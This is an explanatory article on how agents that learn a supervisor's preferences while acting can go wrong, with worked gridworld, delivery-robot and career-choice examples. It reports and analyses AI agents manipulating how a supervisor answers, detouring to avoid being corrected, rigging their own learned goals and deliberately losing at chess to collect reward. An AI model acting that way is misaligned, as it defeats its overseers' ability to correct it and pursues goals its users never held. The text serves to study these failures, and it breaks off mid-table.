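# How agents go wrong while learning a supervisor's preferences

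## What it means to learn a supervisor's preferences while acting

In preference learning, a machine works out what a person wants from what that person does, says or approves of, instead of being given a goal that a programmer wrote beforehand. The machine is the *agent*, and the person is the *supervisor*.

An agent that learns a supervisor's preferences while it works, rather than beforehand, can affect the evidence it learns from. It may choose which question to ask, or avoid the supervisor so that it receives no corrections. It may also break something before the supervisor answers its question.

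### A room with a rug

A *gridworld* is a small world of squares in which an agent moves one step at a time. Researchers like gridworlds because they can check every outcome by hand. In a three-by-three room, for example, the agent starts in the middle of the west side and has to reach a door in the middle of the east side. A rug covers the centre square. The agent can reach the door in two moves by crossing the rug, or in four by going round it.

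After each action, the agent receives an observation, such as what lies on the next square. The sequence of actions and observations so far is the *history*. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing its next action given that history, and the *environment* is the rule that determines what it observes next. If a supervisor is present, how the supervisor will answer a question is also part of the environment. A *reward function* assigns a number to what happens, which determines what the agent should aim for. These definitions come from *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020), which assigns the number to a complete history, from the first action to the last observation.

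Suppose an agent earns 10 points for reaching the door and loses 1 for each move. One supervisor does not mind if the agent steps on the rug, while another would take off 3 points for a step on it.

| Reward function | Across the rug | Round the rug |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor does not mind | 8 | 6 |
| Supervisor minds | 5 | 6 |

The best policy is to cross in one case and go round in the other, and the agent cannot tell from the room which case it is in.

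### From writing rewards to learning them

Here a programmer could simply write in the 3 points, but for most tasks the reward is harder to specify. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be some function of the robot's sensor readings, but nobody knows which function, and a rough attempt often produces behaviour that scores well without satisfying anyone. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists agents that collected intermediate rewards and never reached the goal, and one that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards. A programmer can patch the reward function each time, but the agent may find another loophole in the next round of training. This is why researchers turned to learning the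 reward function from people.

The oldest kind of evidence is the demonstration. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from someone's behaviour, which Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, took to be optimal. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still defines it in much the same way, and warns that several reward functions can fit one behaviour. Demonstrations also have practical limits. Someone has to be able to perform the task, the agent struggles to outperform the demonstrator, and, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out, people often do not demonstrate what they would want a machine to do.

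Judging behaviour is easier than performing it. A person who cannot make a many-jointed robot do a backflip can still tell which of two attempts looks more like one. A supervisor can therefore *compare* two behaviours, or *rate* a single one with a score or a plus or minus. They can also *answer* a question in words. People also reveal a good deal about their preferences without being asked, such as when they push a robot's arm away or reach for the off switch.

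Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that all these kinds of feedback can be described as a choice from a set of options, together with a rule that translates each option into robot behaviour. In a comparison, the options are the two behaviours shown. In a demonstration, they are all the paths the supervisor could have taken. An instruction such as "keep off the rug" translates into the paths that comply with it. A supervisor who gives a plus ranks what the robot did above what they had expected, and one who gives a minus ranks it below. A supervisor who switches the robot off ranks what it has done so far, followed by standing still, above whatever it was about to do.

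Their example of a gridworld with a rug shows how much the kinds of evidence differ. If the supervisor prefers a path around the rug to a path over it, and both paths end at the goal, the agent can rule out every reward function that favors stepping on the rug, but it learns nothing about whether the goal matters. A demonstration of the path around the rug is evidence about both the rug and the goal, because the supervisor could have demonstrated a path that never reached the goal. However, nobody observes the options the supervisor chose from when giving a demonstration. The agent's designers have to guess them, and a wrong guess leads to a wrong inference.

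### How much one choice reveals

People choose badly now and then, so an agent should not treat a single choice as proof. The standard model of a fallible chooser, *noisy rationality* (also Boltzmann rationality), makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to the exponential of its reward:

P(choice c, given R) = exp(β·R(c)) / Σ exp(β·R(c′)), summed over all options c′.

The number β measures how reliable the chooser is. At β = 0, every option is equally likely, so choices give no information about preferences. As β grows, the chooser becomes almost certain to pick the best option. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula as the maximum-entropy distribution, the one that assumes the least, for a chooser whose average reward is within a fixed margin of the best possible.

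In the room example, suppose β is 1, the agent starts with a 50% belief that the supervisor minds about the rug, and the supervisor compares the two paths. If the supervisor minds, going round is worth 6 to them and crossing is worth 5, so they pick the way round with probability e⁶/(e⁶ + e⁵), about 73%. If they don't mind, the values are 6 and 8, and the probability is about 12%. When the supervisor picks the way round, Bayes' rule gives 0.731/(0.731 + 0.119), so the agent's belief that the supervisor minds rises from 50% to 86%. A second such choice would raise it to about 97%. With β = 2, the first choice alone would raise it to 98%, so the agent's belief depends heavily on β, which the designers usually have to assume.

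Christiano and colleagues used this formula for comparisons, but assumed that the human answers at random 10% of the time. Without that assumption, the predicted chance of a mistake shrinks towards zero as one option gets better, whereas real people keep pressing the wrong button at some steady rate. With it, the chance never falls below 5%. Such corrections have limits. Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it is practically impossible for a simple model to fully capture the true relation between preferences and behaviour. For example, a supervisor who walks round rugs out of habit will look to the agent exactly like one who minds stepping on them.

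### Two kinds of unknown environment

The calculation above also assumed that the agent knows how the room works. Inverse reinforcement learning began with the same assumption. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes the basic question as which reward function makes the observed policy optimal in a *known* environment, where "environment" covers everything except the reward. Suppose instead that the agent cannot tell whether the rug is slippery. A supervisor who walks around it may care about the rug, or may only care about reaching the door without falling. An environment is unknown in this first sense when the agent must learn how it works, which can include how the supervisor responds. Armstrong and colleagues allow for this by giving the agent only prior probabilities over possible environments, which it revises as its history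 grows.

In the second sense, an unknown environment is one that was absent from training. The agent may understand its training room perfectly and then enter a room with a glass floor, about which no supervisor has expressed a view. One hope is that learned reward functions transfer to new environments better than copied movements do. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that a learned reward function remains a useful basis when the new setting differs mildly, such as by having some additional states. This depends on what counts as a mild difference, since a glass floor is also just an additional state.

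### Learning first, or learning while acting

A simple approach is to gather evidence about the supervisor's preferences, settle on a reward function, and only then train or release an agent to pursue it. But the evidence covers only the situations the supervisor saw, and a capable agent will find others.

The 2017 system of Christiano and colleagues, which much later work built on, learned a person's preferences while its agent was acting. The agent played Atari games or moved a simulated robot. Periodically, the system showed a person two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. A neural network called the reward predictor fitted a reward function to the answers collected so far, and the agent trained on the predicted rewards while more comparisons came in. People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions. The experiments took between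 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time, and teaching the simulated robot to do a backflip took about 900 judgements.

The best argument for collecting feedback while an agent acts is what happened when the feedback stopped too soon. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) describes an agent playing the table-tennis game Pong. Without new judgements, the reward predictor had to estimate rewards for situations that nobody had assessed, and it sometimes overestimated them. The agent settled into knocking the ball back and forth forever, without winning or losing a point. Fresh comparisons would have let a person mark the endless rally as bad.

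In 2026 both arrangements are in use, mostly for language models. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), today's methods for training a language model after its first pass over text grew up around learning from human feedback, but a learned reward is now optional where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. For medical, legal and financial questions, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, train models on rubrics: a second language model decides whether a response meets each criterion on a list, and the weighted total is the reward. Human preferences are still used too. Anthropic (2026), in the system card for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models, says that it engages crowd workers for "preference selection", among other tasks. The training recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026) includes a stage in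 which a reward model already fitted to preferences scores the new model's own outputs with no new human labels, so the reward, at least, is learned before the new model acts.

*Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) describes agents that learn from real sessions with deployed shopping assistants, with the customer's purchase as the reward. The assistant's recommendations presumably influence what the customer buys, and therefore the reward. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) argues that agents should keep learning after release from whatever reward signal reaches them, and should not have to wait for a human to decide when to update them.

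### When the answer becomes a target

Learning while acting becomes a problem once the agent can foresee how its own behaviour will affect the supervisor's answer. Suppose the agent in the room asks the supervisor about the rug and takes the reply as final. It will cross the rug and count 8 points if the supervisor says "I don't mind", or go round and count 6 if the supervisor says "I mind". If it chooses all its actions, including when and how to ask, to get the highest final count, it has a 2-point incentive to get the answer "I don't mind". It might ask when the supervisor is in a hurry, or word the question so that "I don't mind" is the easier answer.

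Suppose this works on a supervisor who does mind. The *nominal value* of the outcome, measured by the reward function the agent ended up with, is 8. The *true value*, measured by the reward function it should have learnt, is 5, one point less than if it had asked an honest question. The human's feedback has become an optimisation *target*, as Armstrong and colleagues put it, without any malice or dislike of the supervisor.

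If learning and acting were separate stages, the agent would have no stake in which preferences it learned during the first and no way to revise what it had learned during the second. This argument assumes an agent that plans across both stages and scores its plans by the reward function it will end up with. Armstrong and colleagues assume such an agent, one that knows all the relevant probabilities. The argument applies less directly to the 2017 Atari players, which trained to maximise the current estimate of the reward and did not plan around later revisions.

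There is a test for telling learning from steering. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gave that name to a basic fact of probability, also known as the law of total expectation: today's belief must equal the average of the beliefs one expects to hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E,

P(H) = P(H given E)·P(E) + P(H given not-E)·P(not-E).

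The comparison of the two paths follows the rule. Before the supervisor chooses, the agent sees a 42.5% chance that they will pick the way round, which would raise its belief that the supervisor minds to 86%. It sees a 57.5% chance that they will pick the rug, which would lower that belief to 23.4%. The weighted average of the two results is 50%, where the agent began, so although it can expect to become more certain, it cannot expect its belief to move in a direction it chooses.

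Armstrong's post *Learning and manipulating learning*, which introduces the 2020 paper, uses a coin to show how an agent can break the rule. Someone has tossed the coin and covered it. The agent has one reward function if the coin shows heads at the end and another if it shows tails. With the rug room's numbers, heads stands for "does not mind" and tails for "minds". The agent can leave the coin alone, look at it, or make sure it shows heads, turning it over if necessary.

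| What the agent does | Its later belief in heads | Nominal value it can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the coin covered | 1/2 | 6.5 |
| Looks | 1 or 0, equally likely | 7 |
| Makes sure heads is showing | 1 | 8 |

An agent that leaves the coin covered does best to cross the rug, which scores either 8 or 5. Looking is worth half a point more on average, because the agent can then go round when the coin shows tails. That half point is the genuine value of the information. Forcing heads is worth another point, but it shifts the agent's average belief in heads from 1/2 to 1, and the agent knows this in advance. The final belief is still accurate, since the coin does show heads. The rule against such shifts protects beliefs about something fixed, such as how the coin landed. It doesn't cover which side will be showing at the end, because the agent can still turn the coin over.

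Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's policy can shift its expected result in this way, and *uninfluenceable* if it only uncovers facts about the environment that the agent cannot change. A process can pass the averaging test without being uninfluenceable. If the agent turns the coin over without looking, the odds stay even, but the agent ends up with the opposite reward function from the one the toss picked.

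## A delivery robot that avoids being corrected

The agent in the rug room could gain by steering its supervisor's answer. An agent that scores its plans slightly differently will instead go out of its way to avoid the supervisor, because it stands to lose by hearing the answer at all. A well-known example appeared without an author's name on Arbital, a website of explanations about AI alignment. The author is almost certainly Paul Christiano, who later led the work on the Atari players. In the discussion below Armstrong's *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016), Christiano mentions a post of his own that describes "two basic approaches" to the problem, and Armstrong's reply refers to that post's choice between home and office delivery.

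### The detour

A robot has to deliver an item from a store to its user. Based on what it has seen of the user so far, it thinks there is a 60% chance that the user wants the item delivered to their home and a 40% chance that they want it delivered to their office. The robot earns 1 point for delivering to the right address and 0 for the wrong one, and nothing else affects its score. One route to the home passes the restaurant where the user is eating lunch. If the user wants the item at the office and sees the robot heading for the home, they will say so, and the robot will understand and change course.

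The robot follows a simple procedure. It finds the reward function that best explains the user's behaviour so far, then takes the action that maximises it. Home is the likelier address, so for now the robot counts 1 for a delivery to the house and 0 for a delivery to the office. Suppose it also predicts its own future behaviour correctly. If it keeps away from the restaurant, it will certainly deliver to the house, which it values at 1. If it passes the restaurant, there is a 60% chance that the user lets it carry on and a 40% chance that the user sends it to the office, which is worth nothing by the reward function it is using now:

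0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

The robot will therefore accept any detour that costs less than 0.4 points in order to avoid the user.

A robot that valued information correctly would score each delivery by the address the user really wants. If it avoids the user and goes to the house, it will be right 60% of the time, so that plan is worth 0.6. If it meets the user, it will always go to the right address, so that plan is worth 1. The two values are now reversed, and the robot should be willing to give up as much as 0.4 points to find the user.

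The robot still has an incentive to avoid the user in a variant of the procedure where it maximises a weighted mixture of the two reward functions, instead of treating a 60% belief as a certainty. A delivery to the house now counts 0.6 and a delivery to the office 0.4. Avoiding the user is worth 0.6, while meeting the user is worth 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. This reduces the incentive to avoid the user from 0.4 to 0.08.

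For a robot with confidence p in the likelier address, the gap is (1 − p)(2p − 1). It is largest, at 0.125, when the robot is 75% confident, and it disappears at 50%. The forum post *Value learners & wireheading*, about agents that learn their goals and might tamper with the learning, gives an example of the 50% case. A drone carrying a sandwich thinks its customer is equally likely to be at home or at work, and it can find out which at a small loss of value. Judged by its current mixture of the two possible goals, delivering to either address is worth 0.5, with or without the information. The drone therefore has no reason to ask the customer, though it also has no reason to avoid them.

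Making the robot less responsive or less far-sighted does not help much. A robot that ignores corrections will keep delivering to the house even if the user protests, and if the user might switch it off, it again has a reason to take the detour. A robot that does not foresee changes to its reward function has no reason to hide, but it will not look for the user either. In other cases, according to Arbital, it would go round in circles forever without achieving anything.

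*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) argues that most goals are easier to achieve if the agent keeps them, so an agent with almost any goal, not only a delivery robot, has some reason to resist a change. Designers cannot avoid this by starting the agent with no goals, because it would then do nothing, not even learn. An agent that learns while it works has many chances to act on its current goals before the supervisor has finished correcting them. This argument applies to agents that plan ahead and can predict being corrected. A robot that took the shortest route to the likelier address might drive straight past the restaurant.

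### Two ways to stop the robot avoiding its user

The robot could learn preferences about its own conduct the same way it learns preferences about deliveries. It is easy to predict that the user would say no if asked whether the robot should avoid them to prevent correction. Suppose the robot learns from this to subtract d points for avoiding the user. The detour is then worth 1 − d and passing the restaurant is worth 0.6, so the repair works if d is more than 0.4.

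The user has no fundamental interest in how the robot reaches its decisions, so the penalty does not describe anything the user values for its own sake. Arbital therefore calls what the robot learns "robust instructions" rather than human values. The page's author finds this approach more ad hoc and less principled than the other repair, but very easy to adapt to a robot with limited memory that can only reason approximately. The approach requires the robot to recognise when it is planning to avoid its user. A robot that has learned not to turn away from its user might still avoid them by setting out after lunch. Training on approval of single actions belongs to the same family of repairs.

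The other repair leaves the robot's goal fixed and lets only its beliefs change. The goal is to do what the user wants, and what the user wants is a fact for the robot to discover, like the location of the office. Daniel Dewey proposed a rule of this kind in 2011. The robot scores each possible outcome by the beliefs it would hold after all its observations, including those it has not made yet:

value of a plan = Σ P(h given the plan) · Σ P(R given h) · R(h).

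The first sum runs over complete histories h, and the second over reward functions R. If the robot avoids the user and delivers to the house, it still believes at the end that the house was the right address with probability 0.6, so the plan scores 0.6. If it meets the user, there are two possible histories: the user is content and the robot delivers to the house, or the user objects and the robot delivers to the office. Either way, the robot is certain at the end that it delivered to the right address, so the plan scores 1.

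Putting off learning the truth until after the delivery would not help the robot either. If it avoids the user, delivers to the house, and later gets a phone call about where the item should have gone, the call has a 60% chance of raising the score to 1 and a 40% chance of lowering it to 0, so the average score is still 0.6. But if the robot used only its past observations, the rule would revert to the procedure that led to the detour.

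Outside simple examples, a robot cannot apply Dewey's rule exactly, because it cannot compute the probability of every reward function after every possible history. *Value learners & wireheading* argues that the rule works badly with shortcuts. One obvious shortcut is to look only N steps ahead, but the stretch of future the robot considers then moves forward with every step, which is a change for the worse by its present scoring. The robot therefore has a reason to alter itself so that it looks N − 1 steps ahead at the next step, then N − 2, and so on.

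The discussion below the post compares this to a pleasure-seeker who cares only about the next three years and takes out a loan due just after that. In two years, they will be worrying about the repayment, which will spoil the third year. The best three-year plan therefore includes a way to prevent this worry.

Arbital's author finds Dewey's approach more intuitively attractive, but reports becoming much more optimistic about controlling AI after taking the first approach seriously. The author thinks at least one of the two approaches is necessary and does not consider the problem a serious obstacle.

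### Four ways to score a plan

Small changes to Dewey's rule produce very different behaviour. Armstrong (2018) demonstrates this in the two-part post *Reward function learning*, using a household robot that does not yet know whether its job is to cook or wash.

The robot starts in the central square of a small gridworld. The square to the north holds two uncooked pizzas, and the square to the south holds a splatter of mud. A lever one square to the west makes washing the robot's task, and a lever two squares to the east makes cooking its task. As soon as the robot enters a square, it cooks the pizzas, washes the mud or sets the lever there. Until it sets a lever, it gives each task a probability of 50%.

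If the task is cooking, each pizza earns 0.5 points and the mud earns nothing. If the task is washing, the mud earns 0.5 points and the pizzas earn nothing. Either way, every move subtracts 0.05 points except the last, in which the robot walks into a wall and switches itself off.

Armstrong compares four ways to score a plan. They differ in which beliefs about the task the robot uses and which rewards it counts.

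| Way of scoring | Beliefs about the task | Rewards counted |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Those it will hold at the end | All, from the first move |
| Future-only | Those it will hold at the end | Only those still to come |
| Change-averse | Those it holds now | All, from the first move |
| Volatile | Those it holds as it earns each reward | All, from the first move |

The correct way has the same form as Dewey's rule. Under it, the robot's best plan is north, south, east, east, east. It cooks both pizzas, comes back, sets the lever to cooking and walks into the wall. Its task at the end is cooking, so the two pizzas together earn 1 point. Four penalized moves subtract 0.2, for a total of 0.8. Setting the lever before cooking would take one more penalized move and give 0.75.

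A robot that counts only future rewards starts with the same plan but does not finish it. Once it has cooked the pizzas and returned to the centre, it no longer counts the reward for cooking, so going to the cooking lever would use moves and gain it nothing. From that point on, washing the mud and setting the lever to washing, in either order, would earn it 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35.

- If it sets the lever first, it finishes as a washing robot. Over the whole run, the mud earns 0.5, the pizzas earn nothing and five moves cost 0.25, which leaves 0.25.
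- If it washes first, the mud is then in the past too, so it never goes to the lever and switches itself off. Its belief is still 50% for each task, so the pizzas and the mud together count half of 1.5, or 0.75. Three moves cost 0.15, which leaves 0.6.

A more sophisticated version could foresee this and protect its plan by washing the mud first, so that no washing was left to divert it later. It would then set the lever to cooking and go back for the pizzas. That takes seven penalized moves and gives 0.65, still less than 0.8.

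Change-averse scoring is the mistake the delivery robot made with its weighted mixture. Armstrong illustrates it by moving each lever into the room with the matching job, so entering the pizza room makes cooking his robot's task. At the start the robot gives each task 50%, and its best plan is to do both jobs, which takes three moves penalized 0.05 each and is worth 0.75 − 0.15 = 0.6. But as soon as it enters the pizza room, it becomes certain that its task is cooking. Washing now counts for nothing, so it walks into the wall. The run was worth only 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 by its original beliefs, but 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 by its new ones. If the robot had foreseen the change, it would have accepted a loss of up to 0.15 to disconnect the lever, much as the delivery robot would accept a loss to avoid the restaurant.

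With the levers back in their original places, a volatile robot collects points for both jobs. It goes east twice to make cooking its task, then returns and cooks the pizzas for 1 point. Next it goes to the western lever to make washing its task, and washes the mud for another 0.5. It loses 0.05 points for each of nine moves, so its total is 1.5 − 0.45 = 1.05. (Armstrong's working subtracts 7/20 instead of 9/20, but gives the right total.) Unlike the future-only and change-averse robots, this one never abandons its own plan. It has the highest score of the four, but only because it changes its task to match whatever job it is about to do.

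### The lever is still within reach

The correct formula makes the robot stick to its plan, but the plan is odd. After cooking the pizzas, the robot walks east to make cooking its task, when it could have switched itself off immediately.

| Plan | Worth if the task is cooking | Worth if the task is washing | Score by the correct formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook, then stop | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.45 |
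| Cook, then set the lever to cooking | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.8 |

Stopping at once is better by 0.15 whichever task is the right one, because the trip to the lever only uses up moves. Yet the formula gives the trip a higher score because it turns a 50% chance that the cooking counted into a certainty. Armstrong says the later moves only "justify" the first one. These later moves also make the robot harder to train. Common methods such as Q-learning update an estimate after each move, but cooking seems to be worth 0.45 when the robot does it and becomes worth 0.95 only when the robot reaches the lever.

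The lever causes the problem, not the calculation. In another version, Armstrong replaces the lever with the robot's owner, who has already decided between cooking and washing and will tell the robot if it visits. If the robot cooks first and visits afterwards, it is equally likely to learn that the run was worth 0.8 or −0.2, so the plan scores 0.3. Stopping at once still scores 0.45, so the robot no longer gains by making the trip after the work is done. In the terms of the coin example, replacing the lever with the owner's settled decision makes the learning process unriggable.

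Christiano and Armstrong disagreed in the 2016 discussion about which of these a real user resembles. Armstrong returned to the delivery robot and supposed that the trip to the office uses more energy. If this lowers the score by 0.2 points and the robot's goal is to deliver wherever the user *says* when asked, an honest question is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92. Forcing the user to say "home" is worth 1, so the robot will do that if it can.

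Christiano replied that this was a strange way to build the robot, and that the natural way is to assume the user's preference exists before the robot acts and to treat the user's words as evidence of it. The robot would then know that a forced "home" is not evidence of the preference, and that going to the house afterwards is worth only 0.6. Christiano thought the robot would manipulate the user only if its designers wrote the rule for interpreting answers directly or let the preference depend on the robot's actions, and that they would do neither. Armstrong answered that most proposals for learning values do at least one of these things, and that nobody had yet offered a decent one that avoids both. Christiano agreed that it is very difficult to specify how a person's words and actions relate to their preferences.

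*Value learners & wireheading* suggests giving the robot a model of future feedback that leaves out its own influence on that feedback. The model does not have to be accurate. If the robot predicts the same answer however it asks, it has no reason to ask manipulatively, though it could still sway the user by accident.

When a reader proposed a similar separation in the comments on *Reward function learning*, Armstrong objected that people's preferences are often not settled before the robot asks. By asking, the robot can learn what the user prefers, but it can also help the user work that out or lead them to form a new preference. Armstrong sees no clean line between these effects, and thinks the last is essential because human preferences are incomplete and contradictory. If the user has never thought about where deliveries should go, the robot's question partly determines their preference,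 as the lever does. A robot that follows the correct formula and can foresee the effect of its wording then has a reason to word the question so that the user settles on the address that is cheaper to reach.

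## Asking a parent for career advice: when an agent can choose what it learns

Armstrong and colleagues (2020) formalized the difference between discovering a preference and creating one. Their example is a child who must become either a banker or a doctor and does not know which.

The child represents the agent, and the parents represent the supervisor. The child asks one parent once and takes the answer as final. Only four histories are possible, because the child can ask the mother or the father and can hear "banker" or "doctor". Rewards come more easily in banking, so a child who adopts the banker's reward function receives 10 points, and one who adopts the doctor's receives 1.

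A learning process is the rule that turns a complete history h into a probability for each reward function R, written P(R given h). The child's rule gives probability 1 to the reward function for whichever career the parent names, "banker" or "doctor", no matter which parent answers.

This definition is deliberately broad. Under it, even an agent that writes "banker" on the ground and then reads it back has a learning process. Armstrong concedes in *Learning and manipulating learning* that "learning" might be better reserved for unriggable processes. But he points out that most people would say an agent that asks its programmer is learning, even though it can often rig the answer.

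In this example, the environment is how each parent would answer if asked. The four possible environments are BB, BD, DB and DD, with the mother's answer first. In BD, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child does not know which environment it is in, so it starts with a *prior*, a probability for each. It scores its plans by Dewey's rule, which evaluates the outcome using the reward function the child holds at the end.

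### One rule, three sets of beliefs

| What the child believes | Value of asking the mother | Value of asking the father | The learning process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree: BB or DD, equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four environments are equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

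If the parents agree, there is a fact about which career is right, and asking either parent reveals it. A learning process is uninfluenceable if it always works like this. It must be possible to say which reward function is right in each environment E, or at least how probable each one is, and then to get the agent's beliefs after any history by working out which environment it is probably in:

P(R given h) = Σ P(R given E) · P(E given h), summed over all environments E.

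The agent's actions can change how much it learns about E, but not which reward function goes with E. For the child whose parents agree, banking goes with BB and medicine with DD. The formula then gives the same beliefs as the child's rule.

If all four environments are equally likely, the mother and the father each have a 50% chance of saying "banker". The child cannot make banking any likelier by its choice of parent, and this is what makes the process unriggable. To write the condition as a formula, Armstrong and colleagues average the reward functions themselves. The expected reward function after a complete history is

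e(h) = Σ P(R given h) · R, summed over all reward functions R.

The process is unriggable if, from any point in the history, the average

Σ P(h given the history so far and the policy) · e(h)

is the same for every policy. Here it is half the banker's reward function plus half the doctor's, whichever parent the child asks. This is the averaging test for beliefs, applied to reward functions, and mathematicians call a quantity that passes it a martingale.

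Yet this process is not uninfluenceable, which Armstrong and colleagues prove by contradiction. Suppose the first formula held, so that each environment had its own probabilities for the two careers. If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", it is in BB or BD with equal probability, and banking is the right career with probability 1. An average of two probabilities can be 1 only if both are 1, so banking must be the right career in BD. But if the child asks the father and hears "doctor", it is in BD or DD, and medicine is the right career with probability 1. By the same argument, medicine must be the right career in BD. Both cannot be true. In BD the child's career depends on which parent it asks, even though it could not have known this beforehand, so the child is not discovering a fact about its environment.

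A child who knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor" can choose the answer by choosing which parent to ask. If it asks its mother, it becomes a banker and receives 10 points, and if it asks its father, it becomes a doctor and receives 1. Armstrong and colleagues say that this is not really a learning process.

The child follows the same rule in all three cases and only its beliefs about its parents differ, so a designer can't tell from the rule alone whether the agent can rig it. A small change in what the agent can do can also make the process riggable. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that guards the secret parts of an internet forum and earns a reward for admitting users who know the password. The process is still unriggable if the bot can ask users for the password. But if it can also say other things to them, it has a reason to give them the password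 while nominally asking for it.

### When the odds are even but the agent still interferes

A process that is unriggable but influenceable depends on a coincidence. The child's process is unriggable only if BD and DB are equally likely, and nothing keeps their probabilities equal. In *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* (2021), Armstrong imagines the child finding one parent's diary before asking.

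Suppose all four environments are equally likely and the diary shows what the mother would say. If she would say "banker", the child asks her and receives 10 points. If she would say "doctor", the child asks the father instead, which is worth 5.5 points on average. Reading the diary raises the expected value from 5.5 to 7.75 and the chance of becoming a banker from 50% to 75%. The child has used accurate information to make the higher-scoring career more likely. If the parents had agreed on an answer beforehand, reading the diary would only have let the child learn its career a little earlier.

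An agent may gain by reversing what it learns, even when the odds cannot shift. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess, with a coin toss deciding its side. On heads, it plays white and earns 1 point if white wins. On tails, it plays black and earns 1 point if white does not win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides.

The process is unriggable, because the agent has a 50% chance of being rewarded for a white win whether or not it swaps. But after a swap, it earns its point when its opponent does well, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning. If the agent would normally win half its games and draw none, the swap raises its nominal value from 0.5 to almost 1. Its true value, measured by the reward function that matches its side, falls to almost 0.

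The agent in the earlier coin example gained nothing by turning the coin over without looking. The chess player gains because the coin determines both its goal and its side, and the swap changes which goal is paired with which side. Armstrong had noticed a similar problem by 2014. *Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death* proposes a condition that stops an agent from distorting what it learns about morality, but warns that a problem remains when moral and physical information come together.

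Impatience can also motivate an agent to influence what it learns. *Uninfluenceable learning agents* (2017) describes an agent that can either wait for a human to confirm its reward function or pick one at random. Both options give even odds, so picking at random is not rigging. Suppose the child could choose its career immediately by tossing a coin, but would lose 2 points by waiting for a parent. Tossing the coin would then be worth 5.5 points and waiting 3.5, so the child would pursue a definite career without any parent having a say in it.

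### Finding a fact to fit the process

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. In their 2020 paper, Armstrong and colleagues prove a surprising partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly with a larger set of environments, that matches it in two ways. Each action has the same chance of producing each observation in both processes, and the expected reward function after every history is the same in both. An agent that maximises expected value will therefore behave identically under either process.

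Armstrong's 2021 post explains this with a ghost that has already decided on the child's career. Once the child chooses which parent to ask, the ghost possesses that parent and gives its own answer. If the ghost is equally likely to favour either career, the child has a 50% chance of hearing "banker" from either parent, just as when all four environments were equally likely. But now the ghost's decision is a fact the child can discover. Reading the ghost's diary would change the child's expectations about both parents equally, so the process would remain unriggable.

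The 2020 paper keeps the four original environments instead, and attaches a new reward function to each.

| Environment | Reward function attached to it | Points |
|---|---|---|
| BB | 3/2 banker − 1/2 doctor | 14.5 |
| BD or DB | 1/2 banker + 1/2 doctor | 5.5 |
| DD | −1/2 banker + 3/2 doctor | −3.5 |

Before the child asks anyone, its expected reward function is half banker and half doctor. Hearing "banker" from one parent changes this to fully banker, which adds half of the banker's reward function and subtracts half of the doctor's. Hearing "doctor" does the opposite. The construction makes these adjustments for both parents' answers, including the one the child will never hear. In BB it makes the "banker" adjustment twice, which gives 3/2 of the banker's reward function and −1/2 of the doctor's. In BD and DB the two adjustments cancel, which leaves the original half-and-half mix.

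This reproduces the child's original rule. If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", it is equally likely to be in BB or BD. The average of 3/2 and 1/2 is 1, and the average of −1/2 and 1/2 is 0, which leaves the banker's reward function. In points, the average of 14.5 and 5.5 is 10. If the child asks the father and hears "doctor", it is equally likely to be in BD or DD, and the average of 5.5 and −3.5 is 1, as under the original rule.

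The arithmetic works, but it is hard to believe that anyone wants what these reward functions describe. In BB, the child would be right to value both banking and doing badly as a doctor. The construction is also not unique. It would work equally well to assign twice the banker's reward function to BB, twice the doctor's to DD, and zero reward to the other two, and then nothing the child did would matter if its parents disagreed.

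In some cases the extra environments are impossible. Suppose both parents write down their answers, the child chooses which parent to follow, and then it reads both answers. It now knows exactly which environment it is in, so there are no other environments to average over. If the mother wrote "banker" and the father wrote "doctor" (BD), the reward function for that environment would have to be the banker's when the child chose the mother and the doctor's when it chose the father. Armstrong and colleagues avoid this problem by adding twelve environments in which the child's choice changes what its parents have already written. They give each of the sixteen environments a probability of 1/16, and the child still has a 1 in 4 chance of reading each pair of answers.

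An uninfluenceable process can likewise match the chess player's behaviour only if some environments are ones where the decision to swap changes how the coin lands. With those included, an agent that is merely "learning a fact" will also lose at chess on purpose, so the theorem does not show that unriggable processes are safe. It does show that no test based only on the agent's expected reward functions and the probabilities of its observations can distinguish unriggability from uninfluenceability, unless the test also limits which environments count as possible.

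### Losing under every reward function

Rigging can also make an agent choose an option that is worse by every standard it might adopt. Suppose the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", but now loses 1 point for asking the mother, whichever career is right.

| Reward function | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Banker | 9 | 10 |
| Doctor | 0 | 1 |

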